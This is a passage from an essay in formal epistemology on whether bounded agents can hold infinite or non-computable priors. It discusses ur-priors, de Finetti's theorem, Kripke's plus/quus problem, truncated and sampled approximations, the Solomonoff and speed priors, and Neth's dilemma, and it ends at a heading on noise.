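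Elliott argues that we also can't settle the matter by asking what the agent would choose from other sets of options. An agent that had only two options would normally know that its other options were gone, and that knowledge could change its beliefs and preferences. Its choices would then reflect the changed preferences rather than its original ones.

The far end of the halving prior has the same problem. At one toss per second, toss 10¹⁵ comes after about 32 million years, so nobody will have evidence that distinguishes tails on that toss from tails on the next one. The agent's behavior therefore fits more than one way of dividing probability between them. Lewis's solution was to exclude the less reasonable interpretations, and this might select the halving rule because it continues the pattern most naturally. An agent could then have an infinite prior, but that would depend partly on what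 makes an interpretation reasonable, not only on what the agent does.

### Standards for weighing evidence

Some philosophers think that how a person would respond to evidence determines their prior. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* surveys proposals on which a person's credences at any time should equal an "ur-prior" conditional on all the evidence they have at that time. The ur-prior could be the credences they started life with, the credences they should have without any evidence, their standards for judging evidence, or any function that plays this role in updating.

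One advantage is that the rule corrects mistakes. Suppose someone gives a coin a 0.8 probability of being fair and a 0.2 probability of being two-headed. After two heads, the probability of "fair" should be 0.5, but they miscalculate it as 0.6. If the coin lands heads again and they update from 0.6, they get 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.43. If they go back to the ur-prior and use all three tosses, they get the correct answer, 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or 1/3.

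Infinite priors make the most sense if ur-priors are evidential standards, because nobody then has to entertain the whole prior at any moment. Someone's standards can determine how they would respond to evidence for a theory they have never considered. It is harder to see how an infinite ur-prior could be the credences someone actually has before getting any evidence, because every adult has evidence and it is hard to believe that a newborn has credences in infinitely many theories.

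But people don't always treat new theories as if their prior had included them all along. Meacham describes someone with credence 0.4 in one theory and 0.6 in another who then thinks of a third that seems plausible, but has no probability left for it. If the person had an ur-prior over every possible theory, their earlier credences were a mistake, since they left out a theory to which the ur-prior gave some probability. If the earlier credences were reasonable, the ur-prior must have changed when the person thought of the new theory, so it did not cover every theory from the start.

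It is hard to reconstruct a prior from how someone's beliefs change, because almost any single change could be the result of learning something. Suppose an agent's probability for heads rises from 0.5 to 0.75 for unknown reasons. We can invent an event E that is certain if the coin landed heads and has a probability of 1/3 if it landed tails. Then E has a probability of 2/3, and learning E raises the probability of heads to 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell studied when such a reconstruction is possible. Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) extends their result to cases where the agent might end up with any of several sets of probabilities. In those cases, the reconstruction works only if the old probabilities and the possible new ones satisfy a general form of the reflection principle, which roughly says that an agent's current probabilities should be an average of the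 ones it expects to have later.

Infinite priors add a restriction on which changes learning can explain, because learning an event with probability p can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most 1/p. Suppose an agent switches from giving hypothesis n the weight 1/(n(n + 1)) to giving it the weight 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks faster. No weight grows by a factor of more than 1.5, so learning an event with probability 2/3 could explain the change. If the agent switches the other way, the weight of hypothesis 10 grows by a factor of about 9 and that of hypothesis 20 by about 2,500. The factor keeps increasing without limit for later hypotheses, so no event of positive probability could explain the change. However, if we know only the weights of the first million hypotheses, we can still invent an event that explains how they changed.

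### Different weights, the same predictions forever

Even a complete record of an agent's predictions may not determine its prior. Suppose a sealed device shows heads on every toss under hypothesis v0 and tails on every toss under hypothesis v1. Under a third hypothesis, v, a randomizer inside the device chose between these two behaviors with equal probability before the first toss. The probability that v assigns to any run of tosses is therefore the average of the probabilities that v0 and v1 assign to it.

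One agent gives each of the three hypotheses a weight of 1/3. Another gives v0 and v1 a weight of 1/2 each and ignores v. The probability that the agent with three hypotheses gives any run is

⅓v + ⅓v0 + ⅓v1 = ⅓(½v0 + ½v1) + ⅓v0 + ⅓v1 = ½v0 + ½v1

which is what the other agent gives it. They will make the same predictions forever, whatever they observe. After one heads, the agent that ignores v is certain of v0. The other agent gives v0 a weight of 2/3 and v a weight of 1/3, but both hypotheses now predict endless heads. Its weight on v will never change, because v always makes the same predictions as the whole mixture.

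This holds whatever v0 and v1 predict. Whenever a hypothesis is a mixture of others on the list, we can move its weight to them in the same proportions as in the mixture without changing any prediction. The same is true of the Solomonoff prior if we write it as a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, because some of these are mixtures of others.

Whether the two agents have different priors depends on what the hypotheses are about. If someone could open the device, one agent would give a probability of 1/3 to finding a randomizer and the other would give it zero, so they would bet differently. If the tosses were the only possible evidence, it is hard to see what the agents would disagree about. An account based on behavior would then treat the two sets of weights as one prior written in two ways, while an account based on storage would still count two priors.

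### Two biases that imitate a uniform prior

Now compare a uniform prior over a coin's bias with a prior that is split evenly between the biases 0.211 and 0.789. (More exactly, these are 1/2 − 1/√12 and 1/2 + 1/√12.) They give runs of heads these probabilities:

| Run | Uniform prior | Two biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 heads | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 heads | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 heads | 1/5 = 0.200 | 7/36 ≈ 0.194 |

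Under both priors the order of the tosses doesn't matter, so we can also calculate the probabilities of strings that contain tails from these numbers. For example, the probability of two heads followed by tails is the probability of two heads minus that of three heads, which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The priors therefore agree about every string of up to three tosses. Their predictions first differ on the fourth toss. After three heads, the uniform prior gives another heads a probability of 0.8, and the prior with two biases gives it about 0.778.

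With more biases, the imitation lasts longer:

| Biases | Weights | Matches the uniform prior for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 toss |
| 0.211, 0.789 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3 tosses |
| 0.113, 0.5, 0.887 | 5/18, 8/18, 5/18 | 5 tosses |
| 0.069, 0.330, 0.670, 0.931 | 0.174, 0.326, 0.326, 0.174 | 7 tosses |

In general, n well-chosen biases match the uniform prior for 2n − 1 tosses. The method comes from Gauss, who used it to calculate integrals from a few values of a function.

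The probability of a string of N tosses is the average of a polynomial in θ of degree N. We therefore need n biases that give every polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1 the same average as the uniform prior. There is a polynomial L of degree n whose product with any polynomial of lower degree averages zero under the uniform prior. For n = 2, L is θ² − θ + 1/6. The n roots of L all lie between 0 and 1, and we use them as our biases.

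If f is a polynomial of degree at most 2n − 1, dividing it by L gives f = qL + r, where q and r have degrees below n. Under the uniform prior qL averages zero, so f has the same average as r. At the chosen biases L is zero, so f equals r there too. We can always choose n weights that give the correct average for every polynomial of degree below n, including r, so they also give the correct average for f. Each weight is also positive. For any one of the biases, the product of the squared distances from θ to each of the other biases is a polynomial of degree 2n − 2, so the weights give it the correct average, which is positive. This polynomial is zero at all the other biases, so the remaining bias must have a positive weight.

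No prior on n biases can match the uniform prior for 2n tosses. The product of the squared distances from θ to the n biases is a polynomial in θ of degree 2n. Its average is zero under the finite prior, because it is zero at every bias, but positive under the uniform prior.

If an agent makes only N observations, a prior with finitely many hypotheses can make the same predictions as any given prior over sequences of 0s and 1s. To construct it, we list the 2ᴺ possible strings of observations and treat each as a hypothesis that predicts exactly that string, with a weight equal to the probability the original prior gives it.

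But the finite version can be much more cumbersome than the infinite one. To match the uniform prior for a million tosses, we would need 500,001 biases and their weights, whereas the uniform prior itself needs only two 20-bit counters. Someone looking for the simplest interpretation of the agent would therefore choose the uniform prior, with its uncountably many hypotheses.

### What all the predictions together determine

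An agent's predictions for toss sequences of every length can determine a single prior over a coin's bias. De Finetti proved that if the agent's probabilities for an endless series of tosses never depend on the order of the results, exactly one countably additive prior over biases produces them.

Two different priors can't agree about runs of every length. The probability of k heads in a row is the average of θᵏ, so two priors that agreed would give every power of θ the same average, and therefore every polynomial. Polynomials can come as close as we like to any continuous function between 0 and 1, so the priors would also give every continuous function the same average. These include functions that equal 1 for biases from 0.5 to 0.75 and drop steeply to 0 on either side. As the drop gets steeper, the averages of these functions approach the probability that θ is between 0.5 and 0.75, so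 both priors must give that range the same probability. The same argument works for any other range.

The theorem requires an infinite series. Suppose someone draws both tickets from a box that contains one marked H and one marked T. HT and TH each have probability 1/2, so order doesn't matter. But no prior over biases fits, because HH has probability zero. That would require the bias towards heads to be zero, and then HT would have probability zero too. The theorem also requires a restricted list of hypotheses. If we add the hypothesis that a randomizer picked the coin's bias uniformly, we can again shift prior probability between hypotheses without changing any prediction.

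De Finetti's theorem therefore gives an agent a definite prior over biases only if there is a fact about what the agent would predict after each possible run, including runs far too long for it to take in.

### Plus, quus and the halving rule

Saul Kripke raised a general version of this problem in 1982, in a book about Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. When we ask for 68 + 57, they answer 125. Kripke imagined a skeptic who claims that this person had always meant "quus" by "plus". Quus is a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Nothing in the person's previous answers rules out the skeptic's claim.

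Even if the person was already disposed to answer 125, that doesn't settle which function they meant, because dispositions are also limited. People have no disposition to give the sum of two numbers so long that they would die before reading them, and they are disposed to make mistakes with some shorter ones. Infinitely many functions agree with everything a person is disposed to say.

A quus-like alternative to the halving prior follows the halving rule up to hypothesis 10¹⁵ and then swaps the weights of each pair of neighboring hypotheses. The agent's dispositions to bet and predict don't extend that far down the list, so they don't favor either prior. Storing the sentence "hypothesis n gets 2⁻ⁿ" doesn't alone settle which prior the agent has, because the skeptic can ask what makes the symbols in it mean halving.

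One response is to ask what the agent would do with more time and memory. This works fairly well for a computer whose program is separate from its memory. If we add memory and leave the program alone, the computer keeps halving, and it would need extra instructions to follow the rule with swapped weights. Kripke objected that real machines melt and break down, and we can only call this a malfunction if we already know which program the machine is supposed to be running. For a brain, we have even less idea what adding memory would mean, and some ways of adding it would change the person's rule. Lewis's response applies here too, since addition is a more natural interpretation than quus of what people do.

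I find no reason here to single out infinite priors.

The skeptic's argument applies equally to addition, which also has infinitely many cases. Anyone who accepts that a child can mean addition after a few hundred sums can accept that an agent has the halving prior on the same grounds.

### A way of learning with no prior behind it

Some dispositions to learn from evidence don't match any prior. *Curve-Fitting for Bayesians?* (Belot 2016) describes a curve-fitter called Polly, who receives exact data points whose coordinates are fractions. She always guesses the polynomial of lowest degree that passes through all the points so far. She guesses a straight line if one fits, a parabola if a line doesn't fit but a parabola does, and so on.

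Suppose a prior matched Polly, so that her guess was always the most probable hypothesis. She will sometimes guess the parabola y = x², so it must have a positive probability, say 0.01. If the first two points she sees are on the parabola, she guesses the straight line through them, so that line must be at least as probable as the parabola. But there are infinitely many such lines, and at most 100 hypotheses can have a probability of 0.01 or more. The same argument works for any other positive probability, so no prior matches Polly.

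Belot finds that giving up countable additivity doesn't help. Allowing infinitely small probabilities does help, because every line can then have the same one, every parabola half that probability, and so on.

The problem disappears if Polly's life is finite. If she could only ever see the parabola's points at x = 0, 1, 2, …, 9, there are 45 pairs of points, each giving a line she might guess. A prior can give the parabola probability 0.01 and each of the 45 lines 0.012, which leaves 0.45 for other hypotheses. More generally, if she could see only finitely many sets of data, a prior can give each line she might guess more weight than any parabola, each parabola more than any cubic, and so on. This finite prior would match every guess she could make from two or more points, although no ordinary prior matches the rule she follows.

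### Asking what would be surprising

Statisticians who use priors on infinite-dimensional spaces, such as the space of all probability distributions on the real line, often don't present those priors as their beliefs. In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild quotes the statistician Subhashis Ghosal, who writes that detailed subjective knowledge about these spaces is typically unavailable. Instead, statisticians generally choose a prior for "tractability, computational convenience and desirable frequentist behavior". A prior has desirable frequentist behavior if it performs well over repeated samples.

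Lopez-Wild proposes starting from judgments that are easier to make. Someone who can't say how probable each sequence of coin tosses is may still know that a long run of heads would surprise them. The person describes a program that generates a series of lists of surprising strings, each at least as demanding as the one before. A prior is compatible with these judgments if it assigns a probability of at most 1/2 to seeing any string on the first list, at most 1/4 to seeing any on the second, and at most 2⁻ⁿ to seeing any on the n-th.

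For example, let the n-th list contain only the string of n heads. A fair coin gives this string a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so it is compatible. A coin that lands heads 40% of the time is also compatible, and so is certainty that every toss will land tails. The uniform prior over biases is not compatible, because it gives two heads a probability of 1/3, which is more than the 1/4 allowed. But if the n-th list contains the string of 2ⁿ heads instead, the uniform prior is compatible, because it gives that string a probability of 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which is less than 2⁻ⁿ. In both series, endless heads is the only completely atypical sequence, but surprise at a run of heads grows more slowly in the second.

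The method therefore produces a set of priors. Someone who wants a single prior can take a computable list of compatible ones and average them with positive weights. Each prior on the list then gives probability 1 to the average's predictions eventually agreeing with its own, but agreement could take longer than any agent's lifetime. The weights are also a prior, and Lopez-Wild acknowledges that the old dispute about how to choose a prior applies to them too.

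Lopez-Wild's first theorem, that every such series of lists has at least one computable compatible prior, is not true in general. For a counterexample, we number all the programs that print 0s and 1s, and for each k we list the first k + 1 symbols that program k prints, if it prints that many. A machine can generate this list by running all the programs side by side. A fair coin gives the string from program k a probability of 2^−(k+1), so the chance that a sequence of tosses begins with a listed string is at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is 1/2. Some sequences therefore begin with none of the listed strings.

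Lopez-Wild's definition allows the agent to use this same list at every level. If it does, a compatible prior must give the listed strings a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ for every n, so it must give them zero. If a computable prior did this, a program could use it to build a sequence one symbol at a time, always choosing a continuation with positive probability. At least one of the two continuations has positive probability at each step, and the program can find one by approximating the probabilities closely enough. The resulting sequence is computable, so some program k prints it. Its first k + 1 symbols are therefore on the list and have probability zero, which contradicts the choice of only continuations with positive probability.

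Compatible priors exist in this case. One example is a fair coin conditioned on the sequence avoiding the list, which a fair coin does with probability at least 1/2. But all the compatible priors are infinitely complex, even though a short program generates the judgments they must fit.

Lopez-Wild's proof arranges the strings not yet ruled out in a tree and divides the probability equally wherever the tree branches. It does not account for dead ends, which are branches where every continuation is eventually ruled out. Any probability assigned to such a branch ends up on surprising strings, and no program can determine in general which branches go on forever.

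The theorem needs a further condition. One sufficient condition is that some computable sequence avoids the first list, because a prior certain of that sequence is computable and compatible, although it leaves the agent nothing to learn. If a program can identify the dead ends, Lopez-Wild's construction also gives a computable, compatible prior, and it spreads the probability more widely.

Neither condition is necessary. Suppose the n-th list contains the first k + n symbols of each program k's output. Every computable sequence still begins with a string on every list, but a fair coin gives the n-th list a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the fair coin is compatible. The agent never has to rule out any finite string completely.

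## Does an agent that approximates a prior have it?

A bounded agent can only approximate most infinite priors. It might keep the first few hypotheses and drop the rest, add hypotheses as time passes, or draw them at random. Whether it has the prior depends on how far its answers can be from the prior's, and on whether it can find out how far off they are.

### Keeping twenty hypotheses

Suppose an agent uses the halving rule for the single-tails device, so the hypothesis that tails comes on toss n has weight 2⁻ⁿ. To save memory, it keeps only the first 20 hypotheses and scales up their weights to sum to one. The dropped hypotheses had a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰, less than one millionth. Before the first toss, dropping them changes no event's probability by more than 2⁻²⁰.

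But a run of heads makes the dropped hypotheses more important. Under the full prior, k heads in a row have probability 2⁻ᵏ, so after k heads the dropped hypotheses have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰/2⁻ᵏ, for k up to 20:

| Heads so far | Weight of the dropped hypotheses | Tails next, full prior | Tails next, 20 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.5000005 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5005 |
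| 15 | 0.031 | 0.5 | 0.516 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | Undefined |

If the truth is hypothesis 25, the agent becomes certain that toss 20 will land tails. When it lands heads, every hypothesis on the list is ruled out and Bayes' rule divides by zero. The agent never finds the truth, because the only hypotheses that still fit the tosses are in the part of the prior that it dropped.

In general, if the dropped hypotheses had a prior weight of d and the data had a probability of q, the dropped hypotheses have a weight of at most d/q after the update. An agent can use this bound to decide how many hypotheses to keep if it still has the halving rule, but not if it stored only a table of 20 weights. For example, after k heads, keeping the first k + 10 hypotheses holds the error below 0.001.

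Truncation does less damage when no hypothesis rules anything out. Suppose an agent considers only the biases 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a coin whose true bias is 0.6. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the data are about 4,700 times as likely under 0.5 as under 0.8, so the agent settles on 0.5. The forum post *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* describes a guarantee of this kind. With enough uniformly sampled data and a list the agent can search completely, the best-fitting hypothesis is probably close to the best one on the list, though even the best one can be far from the truth.

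### Adding hypotheses over time

A list that keeps growing will eventually reach hypothesis 25. *Learning agents with evolving hypothesis classes* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that works with a few explicit theories at a time while a random process suggests new ones. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) gives an upper limit on the number of mistakes such an agent can make.

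In the simplest case, the agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, and each hypothesis predicts the reward for every action with certainty. The agent discards any hypothesis that makes a wrong prediction. It then finds the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts and takes the action predicted to yield it.

Suppose the true hypothesis is on the list. If all the remaining hypotheses predict the same reward for the chosen action, that prediction is correct, because the true hypothesis is one of them. No other action can give a higher reward, because the true hypothesis would have predicted it and the agent would have picked that action. The agent can therefore make a mistake only when the hypotheses predict different rewards for its chosen action, and the reward it receives then refutes at least one of them. So once the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent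 can't make more mistakes than there are hypotheses to rule out.

For example, suppose hypothesis n joins the list at step n² and hypothesis 25 is true. The agent might make a mistake at each of the first 625 steps. By step 1,000,000, 1,000 hypotheses have joined the list, so the agent has made at most 1,000 more mistakes, and fewer than 0.2% of its choices were wrong. If hypothesis n joined at step n³ instead, the true hypothesis would not join until step 15,625, but the agent could make at most 100 mistakes between then and step 1,000,000.

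Sunehag and Hutter prove that an agent's proportion of mistakes approaches zero if its list of hypotheses grows slowly enough. The agent usually can't tell when the list includes the true hypothesis, so it has to keep adding more. The guarantee is weaker when hypotheses only give probabilities, because each new one could start a long period of disagreement.

The proof depends on when hypotheses join the list and in what order, but not on their weights. An agent that follows this method would behave the same way whether the weights were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on or 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. To have the halving prior in particular, the agent must use the weights somewhere, for example by applying Bayes' rule to the current list and all the data so far.

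In the 2013 version, the process that suggests theories plays the role of the prior. The chance that it suggests a theory depends on how simple the theory is and how probable the evidence makes it. Sunehag and Hutter measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the theory from earlier suggestions. No program can compute this length in general, so a practical process could only approximate their ideal. They use the model to defend science against the charge that it is irrational to believe the best available theory when there may be better ones nobody has thought of. In their view, it is enough that science will eventually produce those alternatives, and that it becomes more likely to do so as the evidence for them grows.

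### Drawing hypotheses at random

An agent can sample from the halving prior by flipping a fair coin until it lands heads and counting the flips. The count is n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. To estimate the probability that the device's tails comes on an even-numbered toss, the agent can draw 1,000 hypotheses this way and find the proportion that are even. The exact probability is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

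If the right answer is p and the agent draws N independent samples, the typical error (the standard deviation) is √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 1/3 and N = 1,000, this is about 0.015, so the estimate will be within 0.03 of p about 95% of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The agent can also bound the error without knowing p. By a standard inequality, an estimate from 1,060 samples will be within 0.05 of p at least 99% of the time. The number of hypotheses doesn't appear in these formulas, so sampling is as accurate with infinitely many hypotheses as with two.

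But an approximation with a small absolute error can still miss rare hypotheses. An agent that draws 1,000 hypotheses has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing any beyond the 20th. After ten heads, on average only about one of the 1,000 sampled hypotheses still fits the data, so the agent has almost nothing left to predict with.

The agent can avoid ever running out of hypotheses by sampling from the posterior. After 24 heads, updating the halving prior gives hypothesis 25 a probability of 1/2, hypothesis 26 a probability of 1/4, and so on. The agent can therefore flip its coin as before and add 24 to the count. With 100 draws, its estimate of the probability of tails on the next toss has a typical error of 0.05.

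Most posteriors are harder to sample from. Many practical methods produce each sample by altering the previous one, so the samples are not independent and the formula above no longer applies. Davis also points out in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that for many common problems, no efficient method can guarantee an approximate answer, whatever fixed accuracy we ask for.

### Approximations without an error bound

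An agent with the halving rule can work out how far its answers might be from the prior's and how much more computing would bring them closer. An agent that approximates the Solomonoff prior M, which weights every program by 2 to the power of minus its length, can't do this.

Suppose the agent runs programs for t steps and adds up the weights of those that have printed x, giving a total Mₜ(x). Suppose also that another program could compute a bound E(x, t) on the difference between Mₜ(x) and M(x), and that this bound shrinks to zero as t grows. We could then find M(x) to within 0.001 by increasing t until E(x, t) fell below 0.001 and returning Mₜ(x). The same method would work for any string and any accuracy, so M would be computable. But M isn't computable, so no program can compute such a bound.

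M(0) and M(1) can't add up to more than 1, which gives us bounds on the error. These bounds don't shrink to zero, because they always include the weight of the programs that never print anything.

Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, accepted that we can never know a useful bound on this error, but argued that we rarely need one. We can always compare two models we have found. A 50-bit model that gives the data a probability of 2⁻²⁰ has a weight of 2⁻⁷⁰, which is 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit model that gives the data a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. We can also estimate how well models will predict future data by fitting them to part of the data we have and testing them on the rest.

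This is a good defence of using the approximation, but the test measures how well the agent predicts data like what it has already seen, not how closely it agrees with M. An agent could predict daily temperatures very well and still be far from M's probabilities for almost everything else.

### The speed prior

Another response is to choose a prior that is easier to compute. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and he proposed a prior that favours data that programs can produce quickly. *The New AI* states the requirement behind this prior, which is that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute must be at most inversely proportional to t.

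*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) analyses Schmidhuber's prior and introduces a variant that divides each program's weight by the number of steps it takes to print the data. Under this variant, a 10-bit program that takes 2³⁰ steps contributes 2⁻⁴⁰, while a 25-bit program that takes 2¹⁰ steps contributes 2⁻³⁵, or 32 times as much. Under M, the 10-bit program would contribute 32,768 times as much as the 25-bit one.

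We can compute Schmidhuber's prior in phases, with a known bound on the error. In phase i, every program p of up to i bits runs for 2^(i − |p|) steps, where |p| is its length. Each program that prints x in that phase adds 2⁻ⁱ × 2^−|p| to the probability of x. The weights 2^−|p| of the programs that print x add up to at most 1, so phase i adds at most 2⁻ⁱ. After k phases, the remaining phases together can add at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty phases take about 40 million steps and leave an error of less than one millionth.

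Longer strings have much smaller probabilities, so predicting them takes more phases. Filan and colleagues show that the time needed for a fixed relative accuracy grows at most exponentially with the string's length for Schmidhuber's prior, and at most doubly exponentially for their own. A program prints a sequence in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. For any sequence that can be printed this way, the number of wrong predictions from either prior grows only with the logarithm of the length. An argument like Putnam's shows that neither prior can itself be computable in polynomial time.

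Giving more time to an agent that uses the speed prior brings its answers closer to the speed prior's probabilities, not to those of the Solomonoff prior, M. Rathmanner and Hutter's description of the speed prior as an approximation to M is therefore misleading. The speed prior may be a better target for a bounded agent, but getting close to it doesn't give the agent M.

The forum post *Bounded Solomonoff Induction* instead changes the standard of success. It compares a time-limited predictor with other machines that have about the same amount of time, so the predictor can do well without matching M.

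### Does the agent have a prior of its own?

The claim that a computable agent has the Solomonoff prior, M, faces a strong objection. If a program predicts each symbol from the ones before it, and its probabilities for the next symbol always add up to 1, its predictions define a computable prior. An agent that runs the program follows this prior exactly, so there seems to be no reason to say that it has M and follows it badly.

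For example, suppose an agent predicts the n-th bit by running every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ steps. It then rescales the totals for 0 and 1 so that they add up to 1, or gives each bit a probability of 1/2 if both totals are zero. By Putnam's argument, there is a computable sequence for which this agent never gives the correct next bit a probability above 2/3. M's predictions for the same sequence converge on the correct bits. The agent's predictions therefore don't converge to M's as it gets more data, even though it also gets more computing time for each bit.

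Context tree weighting is an even clearer case. Rathmanner and Hutter call it a very efficient practical approximation of M, but it computes the predictions of its own prior over trees exactly. The tree prior therefore describes everything the agent does, unlike M. M would eventually learn to predict the binary digits of π, while a context tree of limited depth would presumably keep treating them as coin tosses.

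The objection assumes that the agent gives one answer to each question. An agent that keeps running programs while it thinks can change its answer repeatedly without seeing any new data, and no single prior fits all its answers. M could explain why the answers change as they do, since they would converge on it.

A defender of the Solomonoff prior can add that M describes what the agent would do with more resources. We say that a calculator computes π although it shows only ten digits, because its method would give more digits if it had room for them. Similarly, an agent that adds up the weights of programs until its time runs out would get closer to M if it had longer.

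The comparison with the calculator fails because we can't compute an error bound for M. With π, we know how close we are after each digit, and we can work out in advance how much time and memory a thousand digits will take. With M, more time eventually helps with any particular question, but no program can compute how much is enough. To match M's predictions in every case, the agent would need time limits that no program could compute, because any computable limit, however long, gives it a computable prior instead of M.

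Rathmanner and Hutter compare M to perfect chess. A computer could in principle play perfectly by searching every possible game, but this would take far too long, so chess programs look only some moves ahead. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that there is little practical difference between a method that is impossible to compute and one that would take far too long. They may be right that such an ideal is useful as a guide. But looking some moves ahead doesn't give a chess program the perfect strategy, so the comparison doesn't support the claim that the agent has M. The ideal might not always be a good guide either, since Davis notes that simple rules of thumb sometimes do better than approximate Bayesian inference with the same resources.

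### Neth's dilemma

The philosopher Sven Neth argues that approximating the Solomonoff prior also undermines one of the main reasons for wanting it. The versions of M for different universal computers can disagree about what comes next. Defenders reply that the choice of computer matters less as data arrive. Every version gives each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other version gives it, so under each version, their predictions will almost certainly converge. When critics point out that M isn't computable, defenders reply that we can approximate it.

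Neth argues that these two replies don't work together. Every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations can rule out different sequences, so the convergence theorem no longer applies.

Suppose two agents each give half of their prior to a fair coin. The first gives the other half to the sequence 010101…, and the second gives it to 000…. This difference could arise if the agents used different universal computers and each found only one of the two programs before running out of time. Both then observe 0101010101. The first agent now gives endless alternation a probability of 1024/1025, or about 0.999. The second agent ruled out 000… at the second bit, which left only the fair coin, so it gives each value of the next bit a probability of 1/2 and endless alternation a probability of zero. More alternating data will bring the first agent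 closer to certainty but won't change the second agent's predictions.

If we required all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences, they would share an assumption about the world beyond its being computable. M was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption. So a defender has to choose between guaranteed convergence and a prior that can be computed.

Someone might answer that their real prior is M and that the approximation is only a tool for reporting it. Neth replies that this works only if an agent can have M as its prior, and he doubts that a physical agent can represent or act on a prior that isn't computable. Although the dilemma doesn't prove him right about that, it does show that the agent can't claim to have M on the grounds that it learns every computable pattern, because its approximation doesn't learn them all.

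### When does an approximation count?

An agent doesn't necessarily have a prior just because its answers would converge on the prior's with unlimited resources. A program could use Laplace's rule of succession whenever it has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ steps available, and add up Solomonoff's weights when it has more. Its answers would converge on those of Solomonoff's prior, M, but in practice it would only ever use Laplace's rule.

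A stricter test is whether the agent can limit the error in its current answers and work out what it would need to reduce that error as far as we like. The program with Laplace's rule fails this test because nothing limits how far its current answers are from M's.

For agents that sample, another test is how they generate hypotheses. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) develops the view that a mind's subjective probabilities are its propensities to produce different samples. On this view, an agent that draws hypothesis n with probability 2⁻ⁿ has the halving prior, even if it only ever draws one hypothesis and the resulting estimate is very inaccurate.

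This test seems to let a machine have the Solomonoff prior only if the machine has no time limit. A universal computer that reads random bits produces outputs with the right probabilities. A comment on *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* describes another way to sample from a distribution whose probabilities we can only approximate from below. We pick a random number between 0 and 1, add up the probabilities as we discover them, and return the outcome that takes the total past our number. Either method may run for arbitrarily long, or forever. If a bounded agent stops after t steps, the chance that it has produced a given answer is computable, so its propensities don't match M either.

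Here is how the approximations do on the three tests, as long as the agents that use the halving rule have enough memory:

| Agent | Limits its present error and can reduce it as far as we like | Would converge with unlimited resources | Generates hypotheses with the right probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores only 20 weights from the halving prior | No | No | Does not sample |
| Extends its list using the halving rule | Yes | Yes | Does not sample |
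| Samples from the posterior of the halving prior | Yes, with any probability short of certainty | Yes | Yes |
| Adds up Solomonoff's weights until time runs out | No | Yes | Does not sample |

The second test gives the most sensible results. By this test, rounding an answer doesn't change which prior an agent has. An agent that extends its list has the halving prior, while one with a fixed table has a prior over 20 hypotheses. The time-limited Solomonoff agent has a computable prior of its own, if its answers are coherent enough to define one.

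## Could an agent have a prior with no finite description?

There is a short argument that an agent could not have such a prior. Suppose a finite program determines all of the agent's probabilities, and the agent gets no information from anywhere else. If the program can return every probability to any accuracy, the prior is computable by definition, so the program is a finite description of it. If the program returns only finitely many answers because its time or memory runs out, a finite table could list them all.

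The argument fails if something besides a finite program helps determine the agent's probabilities. For example, the agent might contain a quantity with infinitely many digits, flip coins, or consult an endless source of information outside itself.

### Weights with infinitely many digits

Suppose an agent's weight on "two-headed" is the exact voltage on a wire, as a fraction of one volt. If voltages can take any real value, this weight is almost certainly non-computable, because almost all real numbers are.

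Siegelmann and Sontag worked out what a machine could do with such quantities in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994). Their networks have a fixed number of processors, each holding a number between 0 and 1. At every step, each processor multiplies the current numbers and the input by constants called weights and adds up the results. The total becomes the processor's new number, except that a total below 0 becomes 0 and a total above 1 becomes 1. If all the weights are fractions, the networks can compute only what Turing machines can. But if even one weight can be any real number, for every set of finite strings, computable or not, some network can tell which strings belong to it.

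For each input length, some circuit of logic gates gives the right answer for every input of that length. Siegelmann and Sontag write the descriptions of all these circuits one after another as the digits of the weight. The network reads the digits until it reaches the circuit it needs, then simulates it. The weight is in base 9 and uses only even digits, which leaves gaps between the possible values, so the network never has to distinguish two numbers that are almost equal. About 1,000 processors are enough to decide any set of strings.

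We can store a prior in a weight in the same way. We list every pair of a finite string and a level of accuracy, choose a fraction within that accuracy of the string's probability for each pair, and write all the fractions into one number. In theory, a network with about 1,000 processors could therefore have any prior. According to UMass' *Super-Turing Computation*, Siegelmann, Balcázar and Gavaldá later showed that networks can compute more as the complexity (information content) of their weights increases.

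But a network uses only finitely many digits of its weights in a finite time. Siegelmann and Sontag prove that the output during the first T steps depends only on the leading digits of each weight, up to a number proportional to T. A network that makes a billion updates a second for a century takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, so it would give the same answers for the whole century if we cut its weights off after some multiple of that many digits. Siegelmann and Sontag accept this, and compare their weights to the friction in a system of springs. Rounding the friction to a fraction leaves the motion looking the same over any finite period, although the true value affects the long-run behaviour, which an agent with a finite life never reaches.

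### What noise does

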